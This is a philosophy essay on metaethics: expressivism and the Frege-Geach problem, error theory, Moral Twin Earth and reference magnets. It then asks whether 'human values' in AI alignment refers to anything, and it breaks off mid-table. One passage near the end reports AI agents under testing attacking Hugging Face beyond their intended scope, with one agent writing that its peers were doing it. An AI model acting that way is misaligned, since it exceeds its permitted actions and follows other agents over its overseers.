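Expressivists can say that "stealing is not wrong" expresses another attitude, tolerance, which conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, objects that this assumes what they were supposed to explain. If you believe that grass is green and I believe that it isn't, we have the same kind of attitude towards things that can't both be true. But disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes towards the same thing, and expressivists have to explain why nobody can consistently have both. They also need a new attitude for "stealing is wrong and lying is wrong", another for its negation, and so on without end, which Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept. Schroeder thinks that Gibbard does no better, because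 Gibbard describes the attitude behind "stealing is not wrong" only as whatever conflicts with thinking that it is wrong.

Schroeder's own solution is to split disapproval into a general attitude, being for something, and an object, such as blaming people for stealing. The third "not" can then go between the two, as in being for not blaming people for stealing. Being for blaming and being for not blaming are the same attitude towards incompatible things, so they conflict as two intentions can. Schroeder uses this to explain why Geach's argument is valid.

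The solution has a serious drawback. "Or" can join a moral sentence to a factual one, as in "stealing is wrong or grass is green", so Schroeder has to treat factual sentences in the same way. To believe that grass is green becomes, roughly, being for proceeding as if grass is green. The account thus explains factual beliefs by means of a practical attitude, although emotivists set out to separate facts from values. In a book published the same year, Schroeder doubted that the approach would work for tenses or for words like "might". Other expressivists reply that we can accept some basic conflicts between different attitudes, and there may well be a few, such as between believing that it will rain and doubting that it will. Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, suggest that expressivists should instead explain what it is to *think* that two moral sentences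 are inconsistent.

If moral sentences describe facts, "wrong" follows the same logic as "green" and needs no separate explanation. Expressivism does need one, which counts against it but doesn't prove it false. We might accept this disadvantage if the alternative is to believe in moral facts that don't exist.

### Expressivists who believe in moral truth

Unlike Ayer, Blackburn does not deny that it is true that eating people is wrong. He calls his programme quasi-realism, and it aims to show that someone who begins with attitudes can earn the right to talk as realists do. Many quasi-realists rely on minimalism about truth, the view that to call a sentence true is just to assert it. On this view, "It is true that eating people is wrong" means the same as "eating people is wrong", so anyone who disapproves of cannibalism can say it.

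Minimalism alone doesn't solve the Frege-Geach problem. James Dreier imagines people who used to attract Bob's attention by shouting "Hiyo, Bob!" and now do it by saying "Bob is hiyo". The new sentence is grammatical, and we can add that it is true if and only if Bob is hiyo. But we still have no idea what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means.

If quasi-realists succeed, it becomes hard to say what they disagree with realists about. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses this puzzle, which the philosopher David Lewis took up. Dreier suggested in 2004 that the two sides differ in how they explain moral thought. To explain what it is to believe that stealing is wrong, a realist has to mention wrongness at some point, while an expressivist mentions only attitudes such as disapproval or planning.

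A character in Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023) complains that expressivism makes moral condemnation a sham, since people are merely venting their feelings. The expressivist answers that he doesn't think "anything goes", and that people can discuss what to do with care and thought. *Quasi‐realism and Relativism* (2002), a review of an earlier book by Blackburn, raises a harder worry. If an ethic reflects people's attitudes, different attitudes seem to produce different ethics, each with an equal claim to truth.

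Blackburn can reject the last step, because to call a torturer's ethic true is to endorse it, and someone who disapproves of torture does not endorse it. He can also say that tormenting cats would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, because he disapproves of it in that situation too. This is a good answer to the charge that anything goes.

Quasi-realists have a harder time explaining how their own deepest convictions could be wrong. Blackburn says that to think you may be mistaken is to think that you might change your mind if you improved your outlook, for example by becoming better informed or more sympathetic. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this lets you suppose that other people have mistaken views that no improvement would shift, but not that you have such views yourself. Astronomers can suppose this about their own views of astronomy as well as their colleagues'.

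### Error theory

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie accepted that moral sentences are meant to describe facts but argued that there are no such facts, a view called the error theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* (2004) explains that noncognitivists also deny that there are moral facts, but don't infer that moral statements are false. Mackie does infer this, so he has no Frege-Geach problem. On his view, "stealing is wrong" means what it seems to mean, and is false for the same sort of reason as "she is a witch".

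Apart from an argument from moral disagreement, Mackie's main argument was that moral facts would be very strange. The height of Everest gives you a reason to climb it only if you want to climb high mountains. But the wrongness of stealing is supposed to give a thief a reason to stop, whatever he wants. *Truth in Ethics* (Wright 1995) describes the properties that would make moral statements true, on this view, as "queer, intrinsically reason-giving properties" for which science has no explanatory use. Mackie added that we would need a special faculty to detect them. He also asked what in the world the "because" stands for when we say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel.

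Mackie accepted that people can make true evaluations by an agreed standard. The judges at a sheepdog trial, for example, can be right or wrong about which dog did best. But he denied that anyone has to care about a standard regardless of what they want, which is close to what Carnap and Wittgenstein said about absolute judgments of value.

Error theorists, who think that claims like "stealing is wrong" are false, usually deny that this makes stealing permissible. They argue that "permissible", in the moral sense, also fails to describe anything. Similarly, someone who doesn't believe in astrology thinks that the stars neither forbid you to travel today nor permit it. Mackie also didn't want people to give up morality. He spent much of his book working out which rules people with limited sympathy for each other would do well to adopt.

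### Protons and Hitler

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman asked whether moral facts help to explain anything we observe, a test suggested by Quine's account of science. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of what she sees includes a proton. Now suppose you come round a corner, see some youths setting fire to a cat, and immediately judge that what they are doing is wrong. Harman says that to explain your judgment we need the youths, the cat, and facts about your upbringing and psychology, but we don't need to suppose that the act really is wrong, because you would have made the same judgment whether or not it was.

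Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that we often use moral facts to explain things. For example, Hitler's depravity helps explain why he ordered the murder of millions. Sturgeon tests this by asking what would have happened if Hitler had not been depraved. He would have had a very different character and would not have given those orders. The same test applies to the youths and the cat. Two acts cannot differ only in whether they are wrong, so to imagine that the youths were doing nothing wrong, we have to imagine that something else was different too. They might have been bathing the cat, for example, and then you would not have judged that they were doing wrong.

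Harman could object that Sturgeon assumes that burning cats is wrong and that mass murder is depraved. Sturgeon admits this, but says physicists are in the same position. The physicist treats the trail as a sign of a proton only because she already accepts a good deal of physics. Someone who rejected that physics could say that the physicist would have had the same thought on seeing the same trail, whether or not there was a proton.

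Harman answered in 1986 that the test is too easy to pass. If the barometer had not fallen, there would probably have been no storm, but the barometer didn't cause the storm. Depravity could be like the barometer, always accompanying the hatred and ruthlessness that caused Hitler's actions. A realist might answer with an example of Putnam's. A square peg won't go through a round hole of the same width. We can explain this by the peg's shape without listing the positions of its atoms, and the shape is real even though it consists in how the atoms are arranged. Depravity may similarly consist in traits like hatred and ruthlessness.

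This answer shows that moral explanations can be good explanations. But an error theorist can agree that hatred and ruthlessness explain what Hitler did and still deny that their badness is a fact. To rule this out, a realist has to show that badness consists in such traits the way squareness consists in the arrangement of atoms, which Sturgeon's test doesn't do.

Other realists reject Harman's test. They say that moral facts don't have to cause anything, and that we support a moral judgment with moral arguments, much as we support a claim in arithmetic by calculating.

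### Does "no right answer" need an argument?

In "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It" (1996), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised people who say that a hard moral question has no right answer just because nobody can prove one. Suppose you read the arguments about whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed animals and find them evenly matched. Dworkin held that you can then say by default that you don't know, but that you need a positive argument to say there is no right answer, just as you would to say that eating the meat is wrong.

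Proving that the accepted methods can't settle a question doesn't by itself show that the question has no answer. The continuum hypothesis in mathematics is an example. It says that no infinite set is bigger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can't refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it. Some mathematicians conclude that it is neither true nor false, but Gödel thought it was one or the other and that mathematicians should look for better axioms.

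Some moral questions probably lack answers because of vagueness. If you promise to visit a friend "soon", you keep your promise if you come tomorrow and break it if you come in ten years. There may be no day on which a visit first becomes too late, because nothing in the promise or in how people use "soon" determines one. This is the positive argument Dworkin asks for. Some philosophers reject it because they think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. Even if the argument is right, the clear cases still have answers, so you can't excuse a ten-year delay by pointing out that "soon" is vague.

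Options that are hard to compare provide another test. Suppose you are choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because if they were, a small improvement to one, such as an extra £1,000 a year for the lawyer, should make it the better choice, and it doesn't seem to. Joseph Raz concluded from cases like this that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Ruth Chang thinks that such options are "on a par", a fourth way of comparing things besides better, worse and equal.

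But ignorance could produce the same result. Suppose one career would be better for you by the equivalent of £50,000 a year, but you can't tell which. An extra £1,000 for the lawyer wouldn't help you decide. To show that the careers are incomparable, Raz needs to show that you couldn't rank them even if you knew everything about both lives. That is a claim about what makes a life good, so Dworkin is right that it needs defending like any other claim about value. If Raz is right, you learn that choosing either career would not be a mistake, and both are still better than a life spent counting blades of grass.

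Dworkin is less convincing against Mackie. He held that someone who says no act is wrong is taking a position within morality, but the comparison with astrology suggests otherwise. In any case, Mackie gave a reason for thinking there could be no moral facts, rather than arguing from a lack of proof, and a realist has to answer it.

### Companions in guilt

Mackie suggested how a realist could answer. He said that the best reply would be to find "companions in guilt", other things that his argument would also rule out and that we are unwilling to give up. Terence Cuneo does this in *The Normative Web* (2007), using epistemic facts, which are facts about what it is reasonable to believe. His argument is roughly:

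1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo supports the first premise by pointing out that epistemic facts would be strange in the same ways as moral facts. For example, it is unreasonable, given the evidence, to believe that the earth is flat. That fact gives a flat-earther a reason to change his mind even if he doesn't want to. It doesn't seem to cause any of our observations, and it is no easier to say what faculty would detect unreasonableness than what would detect wrongness. Putnam similarly argued that scientists rely on values such as coherence and simplicity. The second premise is hard for an error theorist to deny, because without epistemic facts it can't be reasonable to believe the error theory.

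Some error theorists reject the first premise. They say that evidence gives you a reason to believe something only if you want to know the truth about it, in which case there is nothing strange about such reasons. Thomas Kelly has a good counterexample. Suppose you don't want to know how a film ends, and a stranger on the bus tells you that the detective did it. You now have a reason to believe that, even though you wanted no belief on the subject. Others say that "reasonable" just means "probable given the evidence", and that probability is not a value. This reply is more promising, but even Carnap had to choose on practical grounds between rules for how far evidence supports a theory.

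Jonas Olson is willing to reject the second premise. He points out that an argument can have true premises and a true conclusion even if nobody has a reason to believe that conclusion. His position is consistent, but Mackie needs us to trust his claim that there are no reasons independent of what people want. Most people are less confident of that claim than they are that it is unreasonable to think the earth is flat.

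Expressivists can accept both premises. Gibbard thinks that when we call a belief reasonable, we express our acceptance of norms that permit it, and he says much the same about moral judgments. He can therefore say that there are epistemic and moral facts, as long as saying so is only a way of making epistemic and moral judgments. When he recommends that people believe his own theory, he is then expressing an attitude too, which sounds odd but isn't contradictory.

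The argument therefore works best against people who reject moral facts for being normative but assume that science needs no norms. It doesn't show that any particular moral judgment is true. Someone could also accept that some reasons for belief don't depend on our desires and still doubt that any reasons for action are independent of them.

### What each view implies about answers

Constructivists are cognitivists who hold that moral truths depend on the outcome of some procedure or point of view. John Rawls, for example, asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Constructivists avoid Mackie's strange properties, but Weintraub (2022) argues that some of them face a problem with logic as pressing as the expressivists'. Such a problem might arise if the procedure supports neither "stealing is wrong" nor "stealing is not wrong". If a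 claim is true because the procedure supports it, then neither claim is true.

| View | Does a moral question have an answer? | What would finding it consist in? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes, except perhaps where there is vagueness or incomparability | Discovering a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it |
| Constructivism | Yes, if the procedure gives one | Working out what people would agree to, or what a rational person would have to accept |
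| Expressivism | Ayer says no; quasi-realists say yes, in the minimal sense of "true" | Reaching an attitude that is consistent and informed, and that you would keep if you improved your outlook |
| Error theory | No act is right or wrong, so every claim that one is comes out false | There is no moral fact to find, though people can still work out which rules would serve their purposes |

A realist may think that the question about factory farming has an answer but that nobody will ever find it. Moral facts could be impossible for us to discover, like facts about stars whose light will never reach us. Realists also have to explain how the word "wrong" came to refer to one property and not another.

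Expressivists can make progress on moral questions without moral facts of the kind realists believe in. O'Donovan (2022), in *Meta-Ethical Naturalism and the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, finds it hard to see how people could rationally resolve moral disagreements if moral claims were neither true nor false. But someone who condemns cruelty to dogs but defends treating pigs the same way may be inconsistent even if he is only expressing attitudes, and pointing this out may change his mind. To decide whether to eat pork, a realist and an expressivist would both find out what pigs feel and compare the case with others they are surer about. If they still disagreed, the realist would say that at least one of them had made a mistake. A quasi-realist expressivist would say so too, but he would be expressing his own attitude towards eating pork.

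## Do "good" and "value alignment" refer to anything?

Even if there are moral facts, as realists believe, the question of whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed animals could lack an answer if "wrong" doesn't refer to any one property. People who use the word disagree about almost everything that might define it, which is a reason to doubt that it does. "Value alignment" raises a similar doubt, since nobody can align an AI system with human values if "human values" doesn't refer to anything in particular.

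### How people referred to H2O before chemistry

In 1700 nobody could have given a correct definition of water. People knew it as the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills lakes, but gin is clear too, and muddy water isn't. They were still talking about H2O, and when chemists later worked out its composition, they learned something about the liquid people had been drinking all along. In the 1970s Putnam and another American philosopher, Saul Kripke, explained how this is possible. Their account goes roughly like this:

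1. People apply the word "water" to samples around them, such as the contents of a lake.
2. They use it for anything of the same kind as the samples, whatever that kind turns out to be.
3. The samples are mostly H2O, so "water" refers to H2O.
4. Other speakers pick up the word from these people and refer to the same thing, even if they know very little about it.

Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on people who could.

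He also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anybody knew chemistry, people on both planets would have described "water" the same way. But as Väyrynen explains in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, most philosophers have the strong intuition that our word refers to H2O and theirs to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth points at a lake there and says "That isn't water", and a local says "Yes, it is", both are right, and they don't really disagree.

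This helps moral realists answer an old objection. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that "good" can't mean "pleasant", because someone who knows that a thing is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. He thought the same argument worked against any definition of "good" in terms of natural properties. But people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is. Moore's test may show that two words differ in meaning, but the words could still refer to the same property.

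### Boyd's proposal

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, suggests that "good" works in much the same way. On his theory, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For example, people may be able to recognise easy cases, pass on roughly correct beliefs, and defer to those who know more. The property then "regulates" how people use the word.

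Boyd thinks the property that regulates the use of "good" is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs. These goods probably include friendship, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. The cluster also includes whatever helps these goods support each other, such as mutual respect and democracy. An action is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or strengthens what helps them support each other. He compares promoting these goods to designing a car, where comfort, economy and performance can conflict, but a good engineer finds ways to have more of all of them.

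On this view, people can learn what is good by observation, including by observing political experiments. Boyd says that people could see how morally peculiar slavery was only after the first limited democracies. It is hard to believe that the slaves themselves couldn't see this earlier. But his theory does explain how people with badly mistaken beliefs can still talk about goodness. Before Darwin, nearly all biologists thought God had designed each animal's body, and they still learned a great deal about anatomy. Someone who thinks that moral laws are God's commands may likewise know a lot about what is good, even if there is no God.

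Boyd also expects some moral questions to have no answer. He compares "good" with "healthy". Medical research can show that one person is healthier than another, sometimes to our surprise, but for some pairs of people no further research would settle which is healthier. Any rule that forced an answer would be artificial. Biologists face a similar problem when one species is slowly splitting into two, but they don't conclude that species don't exist.

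### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with another imaginary planet. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates "good" is producing the most happiness overall.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "good" to judge actions, usually try to do what they call good, and think it matters a great deal. But there the property that regulates the word is passing Kant's test, which an action passes if you could will everyone to act on the same principle.
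3. If Boyd is right, "good" refers to different properties on the two planets.
4. So if a visitor from Earth says it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a local says it would not, both may be right, like the two people looking at the lake.
5. But they seem to disagree.
6. So Boyd's theory is wrong about "good".

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, call a theory of meaning chauvinistic if it ties a word so closely to one group's use of it that real disagreements disappear. Some apparent disagreements should disappear. If Jones says "The national president is a crook" and Smith says he isn't, they may be talking about the presidents of different countries. But a disagreement about whether it is right to kill one person to save many seems real. Horgan and Timmons point out that if two peoples who used moral words differently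 met, they would translate each other's moral words and start arguing.

Horgan and Timmons also give a real example. Putnam wrote that a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, thought it morally impermissible for governments to spend money on welfare and thought even public schools were wrong. Putnam thought this view rested on premises with too little argument behind them. Both were excellent philosophers who knew the relevant facts, and Horgan and Timmons think it very unlikely that more reflection would have led them to agree. If each man's own moral theory determined what he meant by "wrong", the two were talking past each other, which is very hard to believe.

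If Horgan and Timmons are right, Boyd's theory makes questions of value tractable but has an unacceptable consequence. Each community could find out by research what its own word "good" referred to, but two communities might get different answers, and neither answer would show that the other community was mistaken.

Pekka Väyrynen replies that they overlook part of Boyd's theory, which requires a community's use of "good" to lead it towards the truth about goodness. If the two communities would come to agree by continuing to reason without bias, they were probably talking about the same property all along, and Boyd's theory gives the right result. If they would not, then at least one of them started from beliefs that were too inaccurate, is reasoning unreliably, or is using "good" for some other purpose. In that case, Väyrynen says, it is no longer clear that they mean the same thing.

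This reply works well for communities that would come to agree, but is less convincing for those that would not. If a people decided moral questions by inspecting sheep entrails, their method would be unreliable, but most of us would say they were wrong about what is good, not that they were talking about something else.

Other philosophers question whether the visitor and the local need to refer to the same property to disagree. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people can disagree about how to use a word. Two sports fans who know everything about a racehorse may still argue about whether it is an "athlete", perhaps because they are choosing an athlete of the year. David Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), thinks the original example is no longer convincing once it is fully described. He also suggests that a realist could treat moral judgments as descriptions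 and be an expressivist about the last "ought" before a person acts. The visitor and the local could then both describe the killing correctly and still be in conflict over whether to do it.

These suggestions explain why the two argue, but they don't give realists the single answer they hoped for on whether to kill the one person. Both people speak truly, yet they still have what Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude.

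### Reference magnets

David Lewis gave realists another reply. He noticed that usage alone never fixes what a word refers to. Everything people have called "green" so far is green, but it also fits the description "green if examined before 2100, and blue otherwise". We use "green" to refer to the property of being green because that property groups things more naturally. Philosophers now call such properties reference magnets, since they attract reference even when usage fits them imperfectly.

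If some moral property is natural enough, "good" could refer to it on both planets. *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth* (Mokriski, 2020) calls such a property a moral "joint in nature". The visitor and the local would then be talking about the same thing, and at least one would be wrong. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson defended this reply in 2016. They want a single theory of reference to explain both why "wrong" keeps its reference when usage changes and why many descriptive words don't. For example, if everyone gradually began to apply "red" to orange things, the word would probably come to cover orange.

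Physicists have no use for a property like wrongness, so it is not obvious why it should be a reference magnet. Mark van Roojen suggested in 2006 that which properties are natural may depend on the subject, so a property could be natural in ethics but not in physics. In *Good on Twin Earth* (1997), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord similarly proposed that moral words refer to the kinds that matter for how to live rather than the kinds that help to explain events. Both proposals assume that some ways of grouping actions really matter more than others. An error theorist will deny this, but realists can reply that they are only explaining how moral words refer if there are moral facts.

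A strong magnet also creates a problem, because if it can override a whole planet's usage, it can override ours. Suppose that "good" refers to the simplest property anywhere near our use of the word, and that this property is maximising happiness. Then it would be good to kill one person to save many whenever this increased happiness, even if almost nobody would say so after careful thought. Many people would sooner doubt the theory of reference than accept that conclusion.

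### Words that guide action

Ralph Wedgwood explains what moral words refer to by their role in reasoning. Someone who understands "and" will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and A from "A and B". On Wedgwood's view, rules like these determine what "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence. He thinks "ought" also has a rule, but it leads from a judgment to a plan. If you judge that you ought to do something, you are committed to planning to do it. On his view, "ought" refers to whatever property makes this step correct. People on both planets use "good" to guide action in the same way, so on this kind of theory they refer to the same property, even if they apply the word very differently.

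Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, reaches a similar result from the theory that the right interpretation of people's thoughts is the one that makes those people most reasonable. Suppose people blame each other for the acts they call "wrong". They are more reasonable if "wrong" refers to acts that deserve blame than if it refers to, say, acts performed on Tuesdays. This explanation depends on a moral assumption about which acts deserve blame, so it would not persuade someone who thinks that none do.

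In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks what would follow if theories like Wedgwood's were false. There could then be a community whose word "right" guides their actions exactly as our word guides ours but picks out different acts. We can call the property it picks out right*. Suppose that sharing food with strangers is right but not right*, and hoarding it is right* but not right. Both communities agree on all of this. We should share the food in our sense of "should", but not in theirs. Asking which sense we should use raises the same problem, because the question itself uses "should".

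Eklund's worry is about ardent realism, his name for the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. If the other community makes no mistake in hoarding, it is hard to see how reality favours sharing. He thinks the ardent realist's best reply is that no such community could exist, because any word that guides action in this way must refer to the same property. This would solve the problem, but only if a single property makes it correct to go from judging to acting. Realists need an argument for this, and a theory of meaning doesn't seem able to supply one.

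### Platitudes and mixed reference

Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), tried to identify moral properties from all the things people say about them, using a method he took from Lewis. Imagine a detective who says, "X poisoned the soup, Y let X in by the back door, and Z paid them both." We don't yet know who X is, but if only one trio of people fits the story, "X" already refers to someone. Jackson treats moral words in the same way. We collect the platitudes that connect moral words with each other and with the rest of life, such as "if an act is wrong, you ought not to do it" and "people often feel guilty when they have done wrong". We join them into one long sentence, M, and replace each moral word with a variable. Then:

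rightness = the x such that, for some y, z and so on, M(x, y, z, ...)

The formula on the right contains no moral words. It picks out rightness by its place in the network, as the detective's story picks out the poisoner.

Horgan and Timmons object that there are too few platitudes to do this. Utilitarians and Kantians can both accept even an informative-sounding platitude like "Right acts express equal concern and respect", so more than one trio fits the story. We could add a complete moral theory to M, but then people who hold a different theory would mean something else by "right", which is the chauvinism Horgan and Timmons complained about before. Jackson answers by using the platitudes that people would accept after a great deal of further argument, which he calls mature folk morality, and he hopes there will be enough of them. If Putnam and Nozick would never have agreed, Jackson may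 have to say that their words picked out different properties.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, has a different idea, which he calls mixed reference. *A defense of logical positivism (yes, really)* summarises it as the view that a sentence can be about physical things that we reach by following causes and effects, logical systems defined by axioms, or both. For example, "there are three rows of four apples here, so there are 12 apples" combines a fact about the apples on the table with the logical truth that 3 × 4 = 12. Scott Alexander tries the same approach on the claim that the South would have won the American Civil War if Lincoln had kept General McClellan. He suggests that this claim describes what a logical model of the universe would produce from the facts about America at the time.

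A moral claim can combine a logical standard with physical facts too. Suppose the standard is that a division is fair if everyone gets the same amount, and three children each get 200 grams of cake. Then the division is fair. The standard doesn't have to exist as a physical object, any more than the number 12 does, so this account doesn't need Mackie's strange properties.

But we still need to know which standard "right" refers to. Yudkowsky answers that it refers to the standard people are trying to work out when they think about morality. He imagined aliens who care above all about sorting pebbles into heaps with a prime number of pebbles. When they call a heap of 91 "incorrect", what they say is true, because 91 is 7 × 13. They don't disagree with us about morality, because their word means something like "prime". Horgan and Timmons would presumably call this chauvinistic. The idea that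 two sides mean different things, and so don't disagree, is easy to accept for us and the pebble-sorters, who have no rival view about how to treat people, but much harder to accept for Putnam and Nozick.

### What "values" means in "value alignment"

The phrase "aligned with human values" is more obviously ambiguous. In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six things that people might want an AI system to follow. The table shows how they differ, using an example in which Maria tells a shopping assistant that can read her email, "Order me a ham for Sunday lunch, the cheapest you can find." The shop sells a toy ham for doll's houses at £2.

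| What the system follows | What this means | What it does for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally asked for | Orders the £2 toy |
| Intentions | What she meant | Orders the cheapest ham that will feed her guests |
| Revealed preferences | What her choices show that she prefers | Orders the honey-glazed ham, because she always asks for the cheapest and then changes the order |
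| Informed preferences | What she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly | Orders a salmon, because her guests have written to say that they don't eat pork and she hasn't read the email |
| Interests | What is good for her | Suggests putting off the lunch, because she has just had an operation and needs to rest, though she knows this and wants the lunch anyway |
| Moral values | What is morally right | Orders a nut roast, if it is wrong to eat animals |

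Several of these verdicts depend only on facts. We can ask Maria what she meant and check her receipts to see what she usually buys. Informed preferences are harder to determine, because somebody has to decide what counts as thinking clearly. We need a view about what makes a life go well to say what is good for Maria, and a moral view to say whether she should serve a nut roast. Gabriel's last item is ambiguous, since it could mean what is right or what Maria or her society believes is right.

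Choosing between the six is a further question. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of making a system follow certain constraints from the normative problem of choosing those constraints. The paper adds that morality is only one source of constraints. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal, and a good assistant would need to know about both.

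### Does seeking alignment presuppose answers about value?

Some people who work on alignment also say that questions of value have no answers. One might accuse them of contradicting themselves:

1. "This system is aligned with human values" is true or false only if "human values" picks something out.
2. People who seek alignment treat such sentences as true or false.
3. If no question of value has an answer, "human values" picks nothing out.
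4. So people who seek alignment can't consistently hold that no question of value has an answer.

A small objection to the first premise is that a sentence can be false even when a phrase in it refers to nothing. Bertrand Russell, for example, thought that "The present king of France is bald" is false because there is no such king. But we can replace "true or false" with "true" in both premises, because people who seek alignment hope to make the sentence true.

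The third premise is much weaker. An atheist can tell whether a fresco fits Catholic doctrine, because the doctrine exists whether or not God does. Likewise, people value things whether or not anything is really valuable. It is a psychological fact that most people want to stay alive and don't want machines to lie to them. An AI company can also stipulate what "aligned" means. If it means "obeys its user's instructions", then a system that orders Maria the £2 toy is aligned, even though the order is unhelpful.

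We don't need a theory of moral truth to agree that AI agents acted against their testers' intentions. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and called this a misalignment incident. One agent had written that the attack was outside the intended scope but that its peers were doing it.

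Gerrit Großmann doubts, though, that human values provide a definite target. People's values conflict and change over time, and AI systems may help to change them. For example, an assistant might persuade Maria to give up meat and then order her a nut roast. Whether it followed her values depends on whether we mean the ones she had before or after it persuaded her. Großmann also warns against judging a system by its outcomes. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, and the invention had eventually done great harm. If we call the system misaligned for that reason, "misaligned" would apply to anything that ends badly. He thinks people should define the target in advance.

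These are good reasons to say which values we mean, whose they are, and when they are held, but they don't show that "human values" refers to nothing. The price of bread differs between shops and changes over time, and a large bakery can influence it, but there are still facts about its price. A phrase can be vague and still have clear cases, as Boyd said of "healthy". We might call a system clearly aligned if it is aligned under every reasonable reading of "values", and clearly misaligned if it is misaligned under every one.

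By this standard, an assistant that spends all of Maria's savings on 400 hams is clearly misaligned, since she asked for only one even on the most literal reading. But no assistant could be clearly aligned here, because each of the six readings of her request requires something different. Partial determinacy therefore helps more to identify failures than to define success. That may be enough for many purposes, since people who worry about AI mostly worry about disasters that nearly everyone would count as failures.

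An expressivist can use the phrase too. When she says that a system fits human values, she may only be reporting what people care about. If she also means that the system does what is good, she can call this true in the minimal sense that quasi-realists accept. But then she also accepts, in the same sense, that questions of value have answers, so she is not a counterexample to the conclusion. Ayer could use the phrase only to report what people care about.

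What is left of the argument applies to people who contradict themselves by saying both that an aligned system would do what is really good and that no question about what is good has an answer. It doesn't apply to people who say only that the system should do what its users intend. But they have chosen that target over Gabriel's other five, and if asked why it is better, they have to give a reason that is not just a fact about users. An emotivist can recommend the target, but can't say that people who have their facts right and prefer another one are mistaken.

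One response is to let the people a system affects choose its constraints. Steingrüber and Baum explain why this appeals to those who are unsure whether there are moral facts. If we knew a constraint was correct, that would justify imposing it. Since we don't, we need a political justification, such as that everyone had a say. "Aligned with what the voters chose" then refers to something even if there are no moral facts, though the claim that the voters ought to choose is a value judgment.

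People also sometimes defend voting by saying that crowds are wise, usually on the basis of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right about a question with two possible answers, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648), and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is almost always wrong. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer. Someone who turned to voting because he doubted there were moral facts can't use the theorem to show that voters will find them.

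### Human-like philosophy

Even a well-chosen target has to cover cases nobody had in mind when choosing it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that AI systems will often have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, which is much of what philosophers do. He thinks it plausible that some of these cases have no objectively correct answer and that people will still care very much which answer a system adopts. One of his examples is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. We might want a system to extend our moral ideas to the pigs as we would because that way is ours, even if it isn't the only correct one.

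The contrast with "water" is helpful here. If explorers find a strange liquid, its chemical composition determines whether it is water, whatever they expected. If a very capable AI system finds a new way of influencing people, there may be nothing like a chemical composition to determine whether it counts as manipulation. Carlsmith thinks this case could matter enormously, since people may not understand what the system is doing well enough to judge for themselves. If he is right, what settles the matter is how we would extend the concept on reflection. Teaching a system to do this might then be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching them chemistry. (How to train systems to do philosophy is a separate problem.)

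Carlsmith doesn't think the match has to be perfect. Two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be honest whenever it matters, and the same could be true of a person and a machine. But people also differ in how they would extend their ideas, and Putnam and Nozick would probably have extended theirs differently after a lifetime of reflection. He accepts that we have to ask whose philosophy a system should follow, just as we have to ask whose values. On his view, alignment doesn't require objective moral truth, but it does require facts about what particular people would endorse, and for some questions there may be no such facts.

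### Designing a system without knowing which theory is true

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about alignment for many years, argues that different theories about the nature of values call for different AI designs. If moral realism is true, he says, it would be pointless to align a system with human values, and designers should build one that can find out the moral truth and follow it. But if realism is false, that design would be a disaster. He also thinks noncognitivism implies that people can't be wrong about their values. Designers who believed this would see no need for AI systems to help people think about what they value, which would be disastrous if people can be wrong.

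Dai is too quick about noncognitivism, since quasi-realists such as Blackburn do think that people can be wrong about values. He also exaggerates when he says that realism would make alignment with human values pointless, because if Boyd is right, people already know a fair amount about what is good. But his main point doesn't depend on these details. We can set out three designs against three views of what makes a moral judgment correct:

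| Design | A truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks | What people would endorse on reflection | Nothing beyond people's present attitudes |
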